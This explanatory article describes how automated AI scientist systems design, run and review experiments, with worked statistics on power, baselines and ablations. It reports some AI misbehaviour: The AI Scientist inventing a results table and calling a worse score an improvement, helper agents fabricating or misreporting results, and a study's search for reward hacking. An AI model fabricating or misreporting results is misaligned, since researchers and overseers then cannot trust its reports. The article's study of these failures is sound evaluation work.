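# How well automated AI scientist systems design, run and review their own experiments

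## How an automated research system runs a study

An AI scientist system is software built on large language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that carries out most or all of a scientific study, from the hypothesis to the written paper. Machines that cycle between hypothesis and experiment are older than language models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces them back two decades to the "Robot Scientist", which ran yeast-genetics experiments and interpreted the results. By the paper's definition, the newer systems are distinct because the software, rather than a person, selects the next action within a stage of the research.

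The best-known example is The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI developed with researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Oxford. It first appeared in 2024, and a redesigned second version followed in 2025. According to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), it does machine learning research because the experiments usually take place entirely on a computer.

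### A small study about mushrooms

To help keep the experimental terms apart, suppose a researcher has a program that tells poisonous mushrooms from edible ones in photographs. She claims it would do better if it also learned from a grey copy of every photograph, because it would then have to rely on shape.

She has 1,000 labelled photographs. The program learns from 600 of them, the training set. She uses another 200, the validation set, to choose how dark the grey should be and how long to train. She uses the last 200, the test set, only once, for the final measurement. If she had picked the shade of grey using the test set, the shade would partly fit the quirks of those pictures, and the final score would overstate how well her method works.

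The old program is the baseline, the existing method she compares the new one against. It gets 164 of the 200 mushrooms right, or 82%, and the new program gets 170, or 85%. Training starts from random numbers set by a number called the random seed, and reusing a seed reproduces the same run. If she retrains the old program with five different seeds and its score varies between 80% and 85%, the gap of six mushrooms is weak evidence that the new program is better.

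Say the gain survives new seeds. The grey copies also doubled the number of pictures, and that alone might have helped. A control is a comparison condition that differs only in the factor under test: here, a program that trains on the 600 photographs plus 600 duplicates in colour. Suppose, finally, that she had also made the network one layer deeper. She can take that layer out again, keep the grey copies and see whether the gain remains. Such a rerun with one component removed is an ablation. (The control would need the extra layer too.)

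All these devices apply one standard, that an experiment supports a claim only if its result would probably have been different had the claim been false. In probability terms, a result R multiplies the odds on a claim C by P(R | C) / P(R | not C). If the new program would beat the baseline nine times in ten when greyness helps, and eight times in ten when only the extra pictures help, the factor is 0.9/0.8, about 1.1, and she learns almost nothing from a win. Against the colour-duplicate control, the program might still win nine times in ten when greyness helps but only one time in ten when it doesn't, which makes the factor 9.

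### The 2024 version: editing a template

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts each study from a code template that people wrote. The template trains a small model on a standard task within minutes, and its unmodified result is the baseline for the system's experiments. The remaining steps follow in sequence.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
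| Research direction | A field, such as small image-like generators | A working template and one or two example ideas | People |
| Idea | The template and an archive of earlier ideas | A title, a plan, and scores from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility | A language model, which also discards ideas too close to published work |
| Experimental plan | The idea | A list of up to five experiments | A coding assistant driven by the language model, which replans after each result |
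| Code and runs | The plan | Edited code, measurements, plots, a journal of notes | The same assistant, with up to four attempts to repair a failed run |
| Choice of result | The journal | The findings to report | The language model, as it writes |
| Paper | Journal, plots, a literature search | A manuscript in conference format | The language model |
| Review | The text of the finished paper | Scores, strengths, weaknesses, accept or reject | A language model with a reviewer's instructions |

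No person makes any decisions during a run in the rows below the first. In principle, the reviews are added to the archive and guide later ideas, but Lu and colleagues generated the ideas without waiting for the reviews, to save time.

In one of their own examples, the template trained small diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, to reproduce two-dimensional patterns of points, including one shaped like a dinosaur. In its sixth round of ideas, the system proposed splitting the noise-removing network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for local detail, with a learned weighting between them. It scored the idea 9 for interest, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty. On the dinosaur pattern, the KL divergence, which measures how much the generated points differ from the true ones, fell from 0.989 to 0.862.

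The improvement over the baseline is real, but it only weakly supports the explanation. Lu and colleagues read the code and found that the layer meant to enlarge the input of the "local" branch in effect outputs as many dimensions as it receives. They suspect that the two branches work as a mixture of experts, a common design in which several subnetworks share a task. If so, the dinosaur would have improved whether or not anything separated shape from detail. A single network of the same total size would have been a useful control. The automated reviewer asked for more ablations and an explanation of the enlarging step, and it rejected the paper with a 5 out of 10, but it did not identify the fault.

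### The second version: searching a tree

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the template, so the system receives a broad topic and writes its first code from scratch. It also dropped the linear sequence of experiments, in which each change built on the previous one and the experiments tended to be short-sighted.

Yamada and colleagues describe an experiment manager, itself a language-model agent, that divides the work into four stages. The first ends when a minimal prototype runs. The second tunes hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that are fixed before training, and ends when the training curves settle and the code has worked on at least two datasets. The third carries out the research plan, and the fourth runs the ablations. Both of these continue until the computing budget runs out.

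Within each stage, the system grows a tree of attempts. For each node, a language model writes a short plan and code, which the system then runs. If the code crashes, the system labels the node "buggy". If it runs, the system plots the saved results and a model that can read images checks the plots. Unclear labels or misleading plots also make the node buggy. The system then branches from several nodes at once, with some branches trying to repair a buggy node and others refining one that worked. A language model picks the promising nodes by their performance figures, how training progressed and the quality of their plots. At the end of the stage, another model call chooses one node as the starting point for the next stage. Replication nodes repeat the chosen experiment with new random seeds to measure the mean and spread of its results.

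"Non-buggy" means only that the code ran and the figures passed their check. An experiment can meet both conditions without testing its hypothesis. The system chooses among working nodes partly by performance, so a branch where the new method does well has an advantage over one where a stricter comparison makes the gain disappear. Repeating the experiment with new seeds protects against a lucky run, but it can't fix a comparison that was unfair on every seed.

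An annotated search tree that Lu and colleagues published in 2026 shows how much a study can change while the system runs it. The topic was how to stop a network from relying on shortcuts. The root node built a dataset of handwritten digits in which colour revealed the answer. Later nodes fixed a crash, added photographs of faces and then of birds, and rebalanced the groups in both the training and the test data. The last stage removed or varied parts of the method, such as the length of a warm-up period. In a study run by people, several of these changes would be design decisions made before the main experiment, but here the system made them during its search, when some results were already available.

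The study that Yamada and colleagues document most fully began with the theme of a workshop on negative results in deep learning. The system produced about twenty ideas from the theme, and about twenty more after the researchers changed the instructions to favour practical applications. The researchers picked three. One was to add a penalty during training that discourages a network's internal representation of a sequence from changing much between one symbol and the next. This was supposed to help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The ambitious plan included experiments on two standard language datasets and machine translation, a comparison with rival methods, and ablations of the penalty's strength.

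The study reported in the paper was smaller. The system tested the penalty on synthetic arithmetic expressions and found that it did not improve generalisation by much and sometimes interfered with training. For each idea, the researchers had run the whole pipeline several times and kept the best manuscript, without changing its text or code. Lu and colleagues later specified that the choice was based on whether the code implemented the idea correctly and ran without errors, along with fit to the theme and formatting. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out, and add that the aim was to see whether at least one paper could pass peer review (one did), not how often. The paper is therefore the best of an unstated number of attempts, and the check on whether the code did what the idea required was partly done by people.

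Yamada and colleagues then read the code more closely and found an overlap of roughly 57% between the training and test sets. This weakens the negative result, because the claim was about expressions the network had never seen. If more than half of the test items were in the training data, the network could have memorized many of the answers with or without the penalty. The scores might then have been close even if the penalty did help with new expressions. The two workshop reviews that the reviewers allowed them to print do not mention the overlap.

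### Other divisions of the work

In *Agent Laboratory*, Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025) describe a system of the same name, built at the chip company AMD with two universities. A person supplies the research idea, and language-model agents do the rest. A "PhD" and a "Postdoc" agent agree on a plan, and engineer agents prepare the data and write the code. The first two agents then discuss what the results mean, and a "Professor" agent helps write the report. While developing the code, the system keeps a pool of the best programs so far instead of a tree. A language model reads the plan, the code and the output and scores each program from 0 to 1 for how faithfully it carries out the plan, and a better program replaces the weakest one in the pool. Because the score measures faithfulness to the plan rather than performance, a program can score 1 even if the plan lacks a control. Three reviewer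 agents grade the finished report, and the "PhD" agent then either closes the project or returns to an earlier step. Users can let the system run by itself or, in co-pilot mode, inspect the work after every step and send it back with notes.

By 2026 researchers were also giving research questions to general coding agents, which are language models with access to files and a command line. Such an agent works without a research pipeline, so it has no manager to reserve a stage for ablations. Unless its instructions specify these things, the model determines when to stop tuning, which runs count and when to start writing.

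Co-scientist tools leave more to people. They propose and rank hypotheses or analyse data, while people choose and run the physical experiments. One example is Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, Robin found a candidate drug in the literature for a cause of vision loss, proposed experiments and analysed the data.

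### One system as claimant, experimenter and judge

The mushroom researcher also makes the claim, designs the test and reads the result, as most scientists do. But sooner or later, people who don't share her mistaken assumptions see her work, which limits the damage. In an AI scientist system, a mistaken assumption can pass from the code to the paper to the review. If the code relies on the assumption that a random split leaves no expression in both the training and test sets, the paper will describe the test data as new, and a reviewing model that receives only the paper can't check that description. It would have given much the same verdict if the split had been clean, so by the standard above, its verdict is no evidence about the split. Reviewing models may also be generous. Schmidgall and colleagues found that theirs gave Agent Laboratory's papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human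 readers gave them 3.8.

Testing many ideas makes this worse. The 2024 system worked through about fifty ideas in roughly twelve hours, at $10 to $15 per finished paper. If a useless idea has a one-in-twenty chance of beating its baseline by luck, fifty useless ideas will produce two or three apparent discoveries on average, each written up in a polished paper.

Self-testing does much less harm when something other than the model's judgement checks the result. Ding and colleagues point to FunSearch, in which a language model writes candidate programs and a separate evaluator runs and scores them, and to theorem proving, where proof-checking software accepts or rejects each proof. No comparable check exists for a claim like "this penalty helps networks generalise". Someone has to examine how the experiment was done. They need the trace log, which records every step, run and decision, because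 the paper doesn't show enough and the final code usually doesn't either. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

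## Turning a hypothesis into an experiment that can answer it

Many different experiments could be presented as tests of the hypothesis "Grey copies help the mushroom program." To choose one, an agent has to find a measurement that would come out differently if something else explained the gain, and then take enough measurements to detect the difference. In The AI Scientist, most of this happens in the single step where a language model lists the experiments.

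Such a plan can fail in two ways even if all its code runs. The experiment may give the same result whether the hypothesis or a rival explanation is true, or it may be too small to distinguish the effect from chance.

### What published code leaves open

Ding and colleagues argue that publishing the code doesn't expose a bad plan, because the code and results can be complete and correct even if the experiment had no chance of refuting the hypothesis. Suppose the mushroom researcher publishes everything from her first comparison. Anyone can rerun it with her seeds and confirm her numbers, but the rerun still can't separate the effect of greyness from that of the extra pictures.

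Some systems check whether a hypothesis is testable, but according to a survey by Ding and colleagues, they mostly check its form: whether it is specific, falsifiable and about something measurable. An agent can write a hypothesis that passes all these checks without identifying the comparison that would settle it. In one benchmark that the survey cites, models given only a study's topic and research question wrote hypotheses that drifted from the study's eventual conclusion. Their hypotheses came closer only as the benchmark supplied details of the experiment, and by then people had already done much of the design work.

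Statistical testing has a similar gap. Agents now routinely compute p-values (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect), but a typical pipeline has no step for checking whether the test suits the data or whether the experiment is big enough. It also doesn't count the tests that the agent ran and discarded.

Ding and colleagues think the best check is to rerun the experiment with one controlled change. They draw on work on debugging agents, in which replaying a run with one step altered identified the decision behind a failure far more reliably than asking a language model to read the record. The language model did little better than chance. Applying this to experimental design is a reasonable extrapolation. For example, rerunning the mushroom paper's experiment with colour duplicates can test a reader's suspicion that the extra pictures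 explain the gain.

Released code makes that rerun much easier, so it is worth having even though it doesn't show whether the design is sound. The survey also has weaker evidence on how common bad designs are. Ding and colleagues didn't audit a sample of experiments for confounds or size, so their statement that underpowered studies are widespread rests on their reading of the literature.

### How large an experiment has to be

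The statistical power of an experiment is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose the old mushroom program has a true accuracy of 80% and the new one 83%, and the researcher tests each on its own 200 photographs. Statisticians call each of these groups an arm. Both measured accuracies will scatter around the true ones, and the standard error, the typical size of the scatter in the difference between them, is

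√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 200) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 points.

A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens only 5% of the time when two programs are equally good. Here that threshold is 7.6 points. The true difference of 3 points is 0.77 standard errors, so the measured difference must exceed the true one by another 1.19 standard errors to be significant. Under a normal distribution, the probability of this is about 12%.

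The scatter shrinks only with the square root of the number of photographs, so halving the effect quadruples the photographs required. For a power of 80%, a common target, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17) / 0.03² ≈ 2,600 photographs.

The 0.84 is the margin, in standard errors, that turns an even chance of crossing the threshold into an 80% chance.

Testing both programs on the same photographs helps, because then only the photographs on which they disagree affect the comparison. But if they disagree on one in twenty, the statistical power with 200 photographs is still below 50%. These figures also leave out the variation from retraining with new seeds, which makes a real difference even harder to detect.

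An experiment this small would miss a real gain of 3 points 88% of the time. An agent that treats that failure as a refutation discards a good idea on almost no evidence. A comparison of two equally good programs would fail the test 95% of the time, so by the odds formula the failure multiplies the odds that there is no gain by only 0.95/0.88, or 1.08.

Small samples also make positive findings less trustworthy. Suppose an agent tests 100 ideas, of which ten add 3 points and ninety do nothing. With 200 photographs per arm, it detects about one of the ten. Of the ninety, 5% reach statistical significance by chance, and in half of those cases, or about two, the new program looks better. Roughly two in three of the apparent improvements are therefore false.

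| | 200 items per arm | 2,600 items per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a real 3-point gain | 12% | 80% |
| Real gains found, out of 10 | about 1 | about 8 |
| Useless ideas that look like gains, out of 90 | about 2 | about 2 |
| Factor by which a failed test raises the odds of "no gain" | 1.08 | 4.75 |

Even when the real gain passes the threshold, the measurement overstates it, because the threshold is 7.6 points, two and a half times the gain's true size.

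### Six days on two unpublished questions

These calculations assume that somebody has already chosen the effect, the data and the metric. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what agents do when they have to make those choices themselves. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

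Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The first, from a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about whether one can treat a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits and move it by changing the model's weights. The agent had to supply a method, evidence on whether the traits vary independently, and a test on a behaviour it hadn't trained for.

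The second question, from the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN and similar networks, which make predictions from tables of data such as clinical records. These networks lose accuracy without warning when new data no longer resemble the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that works before anyone knows the right answers and doesn't go off when a change in the data leaves accuracy intact. The alarm also had to use a property specific to this kind of network.

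Kirgis and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent framework. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional credits for graphics processors (GPUs) and full access to the web. It could also send drafts to outside AI reviewing tools and to a separate model that was given only the finished paper. The people who wrote the papers helped set budgets they thought sufficient for the question, and gave no hints about promising approaches. People intervened three times: to repair a software fault, add the sixth day and ask for a more readable rewrite.

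| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' overall score | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Exploration | 42 hours planned, settled on a method after 5 | committed to its main finding 40 hours ahead of plan |
| Model credits spent | just over a third | about 40% |

The Personas agent had planned to compare three methods. After a quick test of the first gave some positive results, the agent dropped the other two without trying them. It then chose five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and trained the network on small sets of text it wrote or generated itself. To measure a trait, it mainly counted how many of the network's words came from a list of words typical of that trait.

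David Africa, who graded the paper, called this measure potentially circular. A network trained on formal text will use formal words whether it has acquired a general trait of formality or only the vocabulary, so the count rises in both cases. Africa also wanted a control that trained the network on ordinary instructions, because the agent had compared its trait directions only with random ones. When the agent extended the study to ten traits, the results didn't hold.

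In the TabPFN run, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. It then changed the goal and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, the grader, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, but their failure is little evidence about the signals it didn't try.

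Even the rejections might be weak evidence if the tests were small. Suppose each of six tests had the 12% power of the mushroom experiment. If all six approaches worked, an agent would reject all six 46% of the time (0.88⁶). If none worked, it would reject all six 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Six rejections would therefore be only 1.6 times as likely if none worked as if all did.

Another of the paper's main findings was that a detector can't register a change in the relation between inputs and answers if the inputs stay the same. No experiment could have come out otherwise, because the detector receives only the inputs.

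The TabPFN agent used real tables, but it altered most of them artificially to imitate a change in the data. The detector it finally recommended scored 0.76 on these artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper compared it with other detectors only on the artificial changes.

In both runs, Kirgis and colleagues found that the agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on too little data and rejected it. These weak tests eliminated the most interesting ideas first and left the agents with the least interesting ones. An underpowered test can produce a false negative, and the harm here was greater than a single missed gain because neither agent ever returned to an idea it had dropped.

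### Criticism, caveats and money left over

The agents' own reviewing model never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review, though its usual verdict of "weak reject" was milder than the authors' verdict. It identified several faults that the authors later raised, including the hand-picked traits and the general claim drawn from six failed statistics. But it listed these faults among many minor complaints, and the agents gave the faults and the minor complaints similar weight.

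The usual response was to narrow the claim or add a caveat. This made the papers more honest but did not change the experiments. Nguyen praised how thoroughly the TabPFN paper documented its limitations, but still gave it the lowest possible score. Africa found the Personas paper so heavily hedged that it was hard to see what the agent had done.

Criticism sometimes led to a better test. After its reviewer gave it a score of 3 out of 10, the Personas agent ran stronger experiments. One of them compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The agent accepted this and reported it. Neither agent abandoned its whole approach and started again, although both could have launched a fresh copy of the model with no record of the failed attempts.

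Both agents could have afforded larger experiments, since they left more than half of their model credits unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both could check their spending and remaining time at any time. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

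The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the agent traced the fault to a missing directory. Before the runs, nine of eleven coauthors had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen. Both graders found the initial hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. Africa also found one minor result interesting. Training a network narrowly on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not. He suspected that this was largely because the training texts were small, so the result may be a false negative.

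Kirgis and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, which here would mean hiding or misrepresenting experiments to make the conclusion more attractive. They read the raw model calls and the code and found no significant case. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every instance before the final draft. In general, the agents moved away from marketable claims and towards negative ones. Some coauthors thought that settling so early on a negative result was close to reward hacking, since it gave the agent a paper it could finish.

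To see whether the framework was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own coding framework. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly a hundred hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it began to scale up a candidate. The experiments were again too small, and the paper made no new contribution. The agent did register its hypotheses in advance, and it found a real dataset with a real change in it, which was an improvement on the first run.

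Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders were also coauthors of the evaluation, and each had already answered the question in a particular way. Africa remarked in his review that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, though he said he would leave this out of a real review. The remark may be fair, but a reviewer without a competing paper wouldn't make that sort of objection. No human researcher attempted either question under the same six-day limit, so the scores measure how far the papers fell below the conference's standard but not how a person would have done in the time. The agents also had to produce a paper, and the TabPFN run might have ended differently if they had been allowed to report that they had found nothing.

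Cong Lu, one of the creators of The AI Scientist, objected that the agents had too few guardrails. In Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news story from *Nature*, he says that a stricter framework like his own would easily fix some of the problems. Such a framework could certainly stop an agent from writing a paper before its 42 hours of exploration were over. Kirgis and colleagues had set a similar barrier at 48 hours, but they let a helper agent lift it early if it judged the exploration sufficient. A timetable seems less likely to help an agent notice a circular measurement. Kirgis and colleagues also tried to improve the framework with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, but had little success, partly because that model also drew sweeping conclusions from a single example.

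### Measuring with a simulator that is wrong

Graders can disagree about whether an experiment was well designed. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), a benchmark from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, avoids this by giving agents a question with an exact answer. The agent must measure the thermal properties of a plate of unknown material, which is heated at the front and cools at the back. It receives the data from one experiment and can design up to four more, choosing how strongly and how long to heat the plate and where to put the thermometers. It then fits a supplied heat-flow simulator to the data to estimate how well the plate conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how fast it loses heat to the air.

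In many of the tasks, the simulator has a flaw that the agent isn't told about. For instance, the plate may contain a glued joint or lose heat through its sides, while the simulator assumes a single solid piece with insulated sides. The "real" plate is itself a more detailed simulation, so the true values are known exactly. In about 30% of the tasks the simulator has no flaw, which helps identify agents that distrust everything.

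A good fit can mislead here, because a joint and a poorly conducting material both slow the heat down. In one example, the simulator matches the measured temperatures almost perfectly with a conductivity that is 12% too low. Apart from a small pattern in the errors, the data fit either a joint or a poor conductor. Thermometers on either side of the joint would distinguish the two, because a joint makes the temperature drop sharply at one place.

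For each property, the agent states a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. On a logarithmic scale, the score is

width of the range + 40 × distance by which the range misses the truth,

and lower is better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025 and a vague range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60. A narrow range in the wrong place, 1.15 to 1.25, scores 8.66. An agent gets its best expected score by stating the range it really believes. The choice of experiments earns no marks of its own, but a bad choice leads to a bad or needlessly wide range. Weston and colleagues also use the action logs to examine the experiments directly, for example by calculating how strongly the new data contradict the most plausible wrong simulator.

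Nine models each attempted all 93 tasks three times. The current models handled coarse numerical settings and uninformative data well, and they could pick the right simulator from a list. The table gives results for seven of the models on the 38 tasks where the simulator lacked some real physics and no correct simulator was available.

| Model at its default setting | Truth inside the 95% range | Named the missing physics | Ran a gentle-heating experiment | Used a single dataset for its answer |
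|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% | 50% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% | 70% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 25% | 42% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 14% | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 14% | 31% | 28% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 0% | 28% | 1% |

The two models that succeeded didn't do so by giving wide ranges. GPT-6 Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, and its ranges were no wider than Opus 5.5's. Astra looked for conditions in which the faulty simulator was accurate. For example, some materials conduct heat better as they warm up, but the simulator assumes constant conductivity. An experiment with strong heating therefore measures the conductivity of a hot plate, while the task asks for the value at room temperature. With gentle heating, the plate barely warms, so the false assumption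 causes almost no error.

On one such task, where the true value was 0.70, Astra added gentle experiments and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Opus ran only strong ones and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Opus already had the information to do better, since extending the trend in its own two fits down to zero heating gives 0.71.

Running the right experiment didn't help if the agent then mixed its data with worse data. Sonnet 5.5 ran a gentle experiment in 48 episodes, but in 37 of them it based its final answer on data that the simulator couldn't fit. Even when Opus correctly named the missing physics, its ranges missed the true value 23% of the time. Astra's ranges missed it 18% of the time when Astra didn't name the missing physics, because its experiments had already made that physics unimportant.

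Weston and colleagues then tried hints on the three Claude 5.5 models. Advice to widen the ranges changed nothing. When they described Astra's strategy, the typical error of Opus and Sonnet fell by more than half, but the ranges also narrowed, so they missed the true value nearly as often as before. This hint almost solved the cases where conductivity changes with temperature, because the agent only had to follow one instruction, "heat gently". It helped little with joints, where the agent has to work out where to put the thermometers.

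More reasoning helped a lot, at least for these models. At its maximum setting, Opus wrote about twenty times as much text per task, and 93% of its ranges contained the true value. It improved mostly by choosing more carefully which existing data to trust, and it still ran a gentle experiment in only 18% of episodes. Qwen3.8 wrote nearly as much by default and did badly, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

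Opus at its default setting also ran only about two of its four permitted experiments, while Astra used all four. Credits went unspent in the shadow evaluations too, but here the unused experiments could have supplied the missing data. The benchmark covers only one branch of physics and has no human results for comparison, so it can't show whether a trained experimenter would make the same mistakes less often.

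Checking only the predictions would have missed the problem. The current Claude models and Astra had to predict one further measurement, and the result fell inside their stated range in every episode with missing physics. A wrong conductivity can compensate for a missing joint well enough to predict temperatures.

### When every experiment returns a score

Agents do much better at choosing experiments when someone else has defined success. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight machine learning problems, each with a fixed score to improve. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem and up to 40 hours of computing time on one GPU.

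Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, needing on average 2.3 times less computing time to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide, so the advantage could be slight, but the comparison is demanding because it sets the model's average run against the best expert on each problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn say they deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results. On such problems, a poor experiment gets a poor score, and the model can try something else. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no score that exposed a poor experiment. The Personas agent did get a count of formal words after every run, but the count looked fine and gave it no reason to change the experiment.

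The studies differed in the model used as well as the kind of feedback. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 ran at its highest reasoning setting, at which it also did well on the heated plates. Kirgis and colleagues used the older Opus 4.8. A shadow evaluation of Opus 5.5 at its highest setting would help show how much of the gap comes from the newer model and how much from having a score to aim at.

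## Baselines and controls in machine-learning studies

TasteVal gave the models and the human experts the same problems, scoring method and compute limit, so a better score was evidence of better experiments. An AI scientist system has to arrange such a comparison itself, since it runs both the baseline and the new method and decides how much effort to spend on each.

For the comparison to be fair, the baseline has to be a current method, and the system has to tune it as carefully as the new one. Both methods need the same amount of computing, and both have to run with several random seeds. An ablation then has to show that the claimed cause produces the gain, rather than something that came along with it. A paper can lack any of these and still have a results table, error bars and a section on ablations. (An easy benchmark can flatter a method too, even in a fair comparison.)

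### A gain that disappears after tuning

In this invented example, the mushroom researcher now has 10,000 test photographs. Her old program gets 84% of them right at its default settings. Her new program, which is also trained on grey copies of the training photographs, gets 87%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points, so the 3-point gain is about six standard errors, too large to be explained by luck in the choice of test photographs.

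A researcher tried twenty learning rates for the new program but did not tune the learning rate for the old one. When a colleague gave the old program the same twenty trials, it scored 88%.

| Comparison | Old program | New program | Apparent effect of the grey copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new program tuned | 84% | 87% | 3-point gain |
| Both programs tuned | 88% | 87% | 1-point loss |

Every number in the first comparison was correct, but the new program would probably have beaten the untuned one whether or not grey copies help, so the result is very weak evidence that they do. A larger test set would only have made the researcher more confident in the comparison.

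Tuning alone can produce a gain of several points. If a program's true accuracy across settings follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five settings is on average 1.16 standard deviations, or 2.3 points, more accurate than one picked at random. The best of twenty is on average 1.87 standard deviations, or 3.7 points, more accurate. Two identical programs can therefore end up almost 4 points apart because twenty settings were tried for the first and a single setting for the second.

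A sentence such as "we used the recommended settings for the baseline" sounds fair but can hide unequal tuning. Readers need to know how many settings the researcher tried for each method. They also need to know the field, because even the tuned baseline is the wrong one if a method published last year scores 91%.

The design of the first AI Scientist gives a new method an advantage over the baseline. The system can revise the new method over as many as five experiments, while the baseline is the template's unmodified result. People can reduce the problem by tuning the template beforehand, and Lu and colleagues did a little of this for their diffusion models. In one of the papers they highlight, the system tried several configurations before finding that a network learned faster when its layers had different learning rates. A fair baseline would have been a single learning rate chosen from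 the same number of trials.

### Computing, seeds and the claimed cause

A new method often uses a bigger network. In the dinosaur study, the second branch roughly doubled the number of parameters (the values a network adjusts as it learns) and the computation per step. Larger networks often do better, so size alone might account for much of the gain.

In *StyleFusion*, the system added a "style adapter" to a small language model so that the model could adjust to the style of the text. The scores were strong, but Lu and colleagues suspected that the result might be trivial because the adapter also added parameters. They also noticed that the adapter's style labels appeared to be random and changed at every training step. If so, the adapter can't have learned about style from them. An ablation that kept the adapter and dropped the labels would probably have left the score unchanged, which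 would have refuted the paper's explanation.

They describe this as a general weakness. The system ran so few experiments per idea that it struggled to control for the number of parameters, the amount of computation or the running time, which they write "often leads to deceptive or inaccurate conclusions". They expected the problem to ease as computing got cheaper. That seems right for controls left out because of their cost, but cheaper computing won't help when the system fails to identify a control it needs.

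Seeds matter because retraining changes the score. If the standard deviation across seeds is 1.5 points, the difference between one run of each program has a standard error of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, however many test photographs there are. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to 1.5 × √(2/5), or about 0.95 points. A true gain of 2 points cannot be distinguished from seed variation with one run of each program, but is just about detectable with five. The AI Scientist's language-model template ran three seeds on a collection of Shakespeare's works and only one on each of two other text collections, so it could not estimate the scatter on those two.

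Ablations can also be unfair. If the mushroom researcher tunes the learning rate with the grey copies in place and then removes them, a fall in the score might come from running the new version at a learning rate she chose for the old one. Strictly, each version needs its own tuning, which is one reason good ablations take a lot of compute.

Telling a system to include ablations can lead it to fabricate them. An early version of the writing instructions in The AI Scientist required confidence intervals and ablation studies in every paper. The system had not always run any ablations, and in rare cases it invented an entire table of results. Lu and colleagues solved this by telling it to include only results it had directly observed, which removed the false table but still left the paper without an ablation.

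### The developers' reading of one paper

Lu and colleagues checked the dinosaur paper in detail. Its main numbers matched the experimental logs exactly, and the system had rounded them correctly.

On a pattern of two crescents, the KL divergence rose from 0.090 to 0.093. Lower is better, so the new method did slightly worse, but the paper reported a "3.3% improvement". A change that small could be noise in either direction.

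The paper's explanation was harder to judge. The weighting between the two branches changed as the noise disappeared, which Lu and colleagues took as a sign that the branches were doing different things. This is some evidence for the explanation, but they suspected a mixture of experts, which might behave the same way. They compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it worked. They suggested that a supervisor might tell such a researcher to study mixtures of experts instead.

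Other papers contained simpler errors. The system sometimes changed the metric, for instance by altering the loss function (the quantity a network learns to minimise), and then compared its result with the baseline's score on the old metric. It sometimes failed to tell which of two numbers was larger. A few of its language models scored better because information from later in the text had leaked into their input, an advantage the baseline didn't have. Lu and colleagues advised readers not to take the papers at face value and to treat them as hints worth following up.

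### An outside test with film ratings

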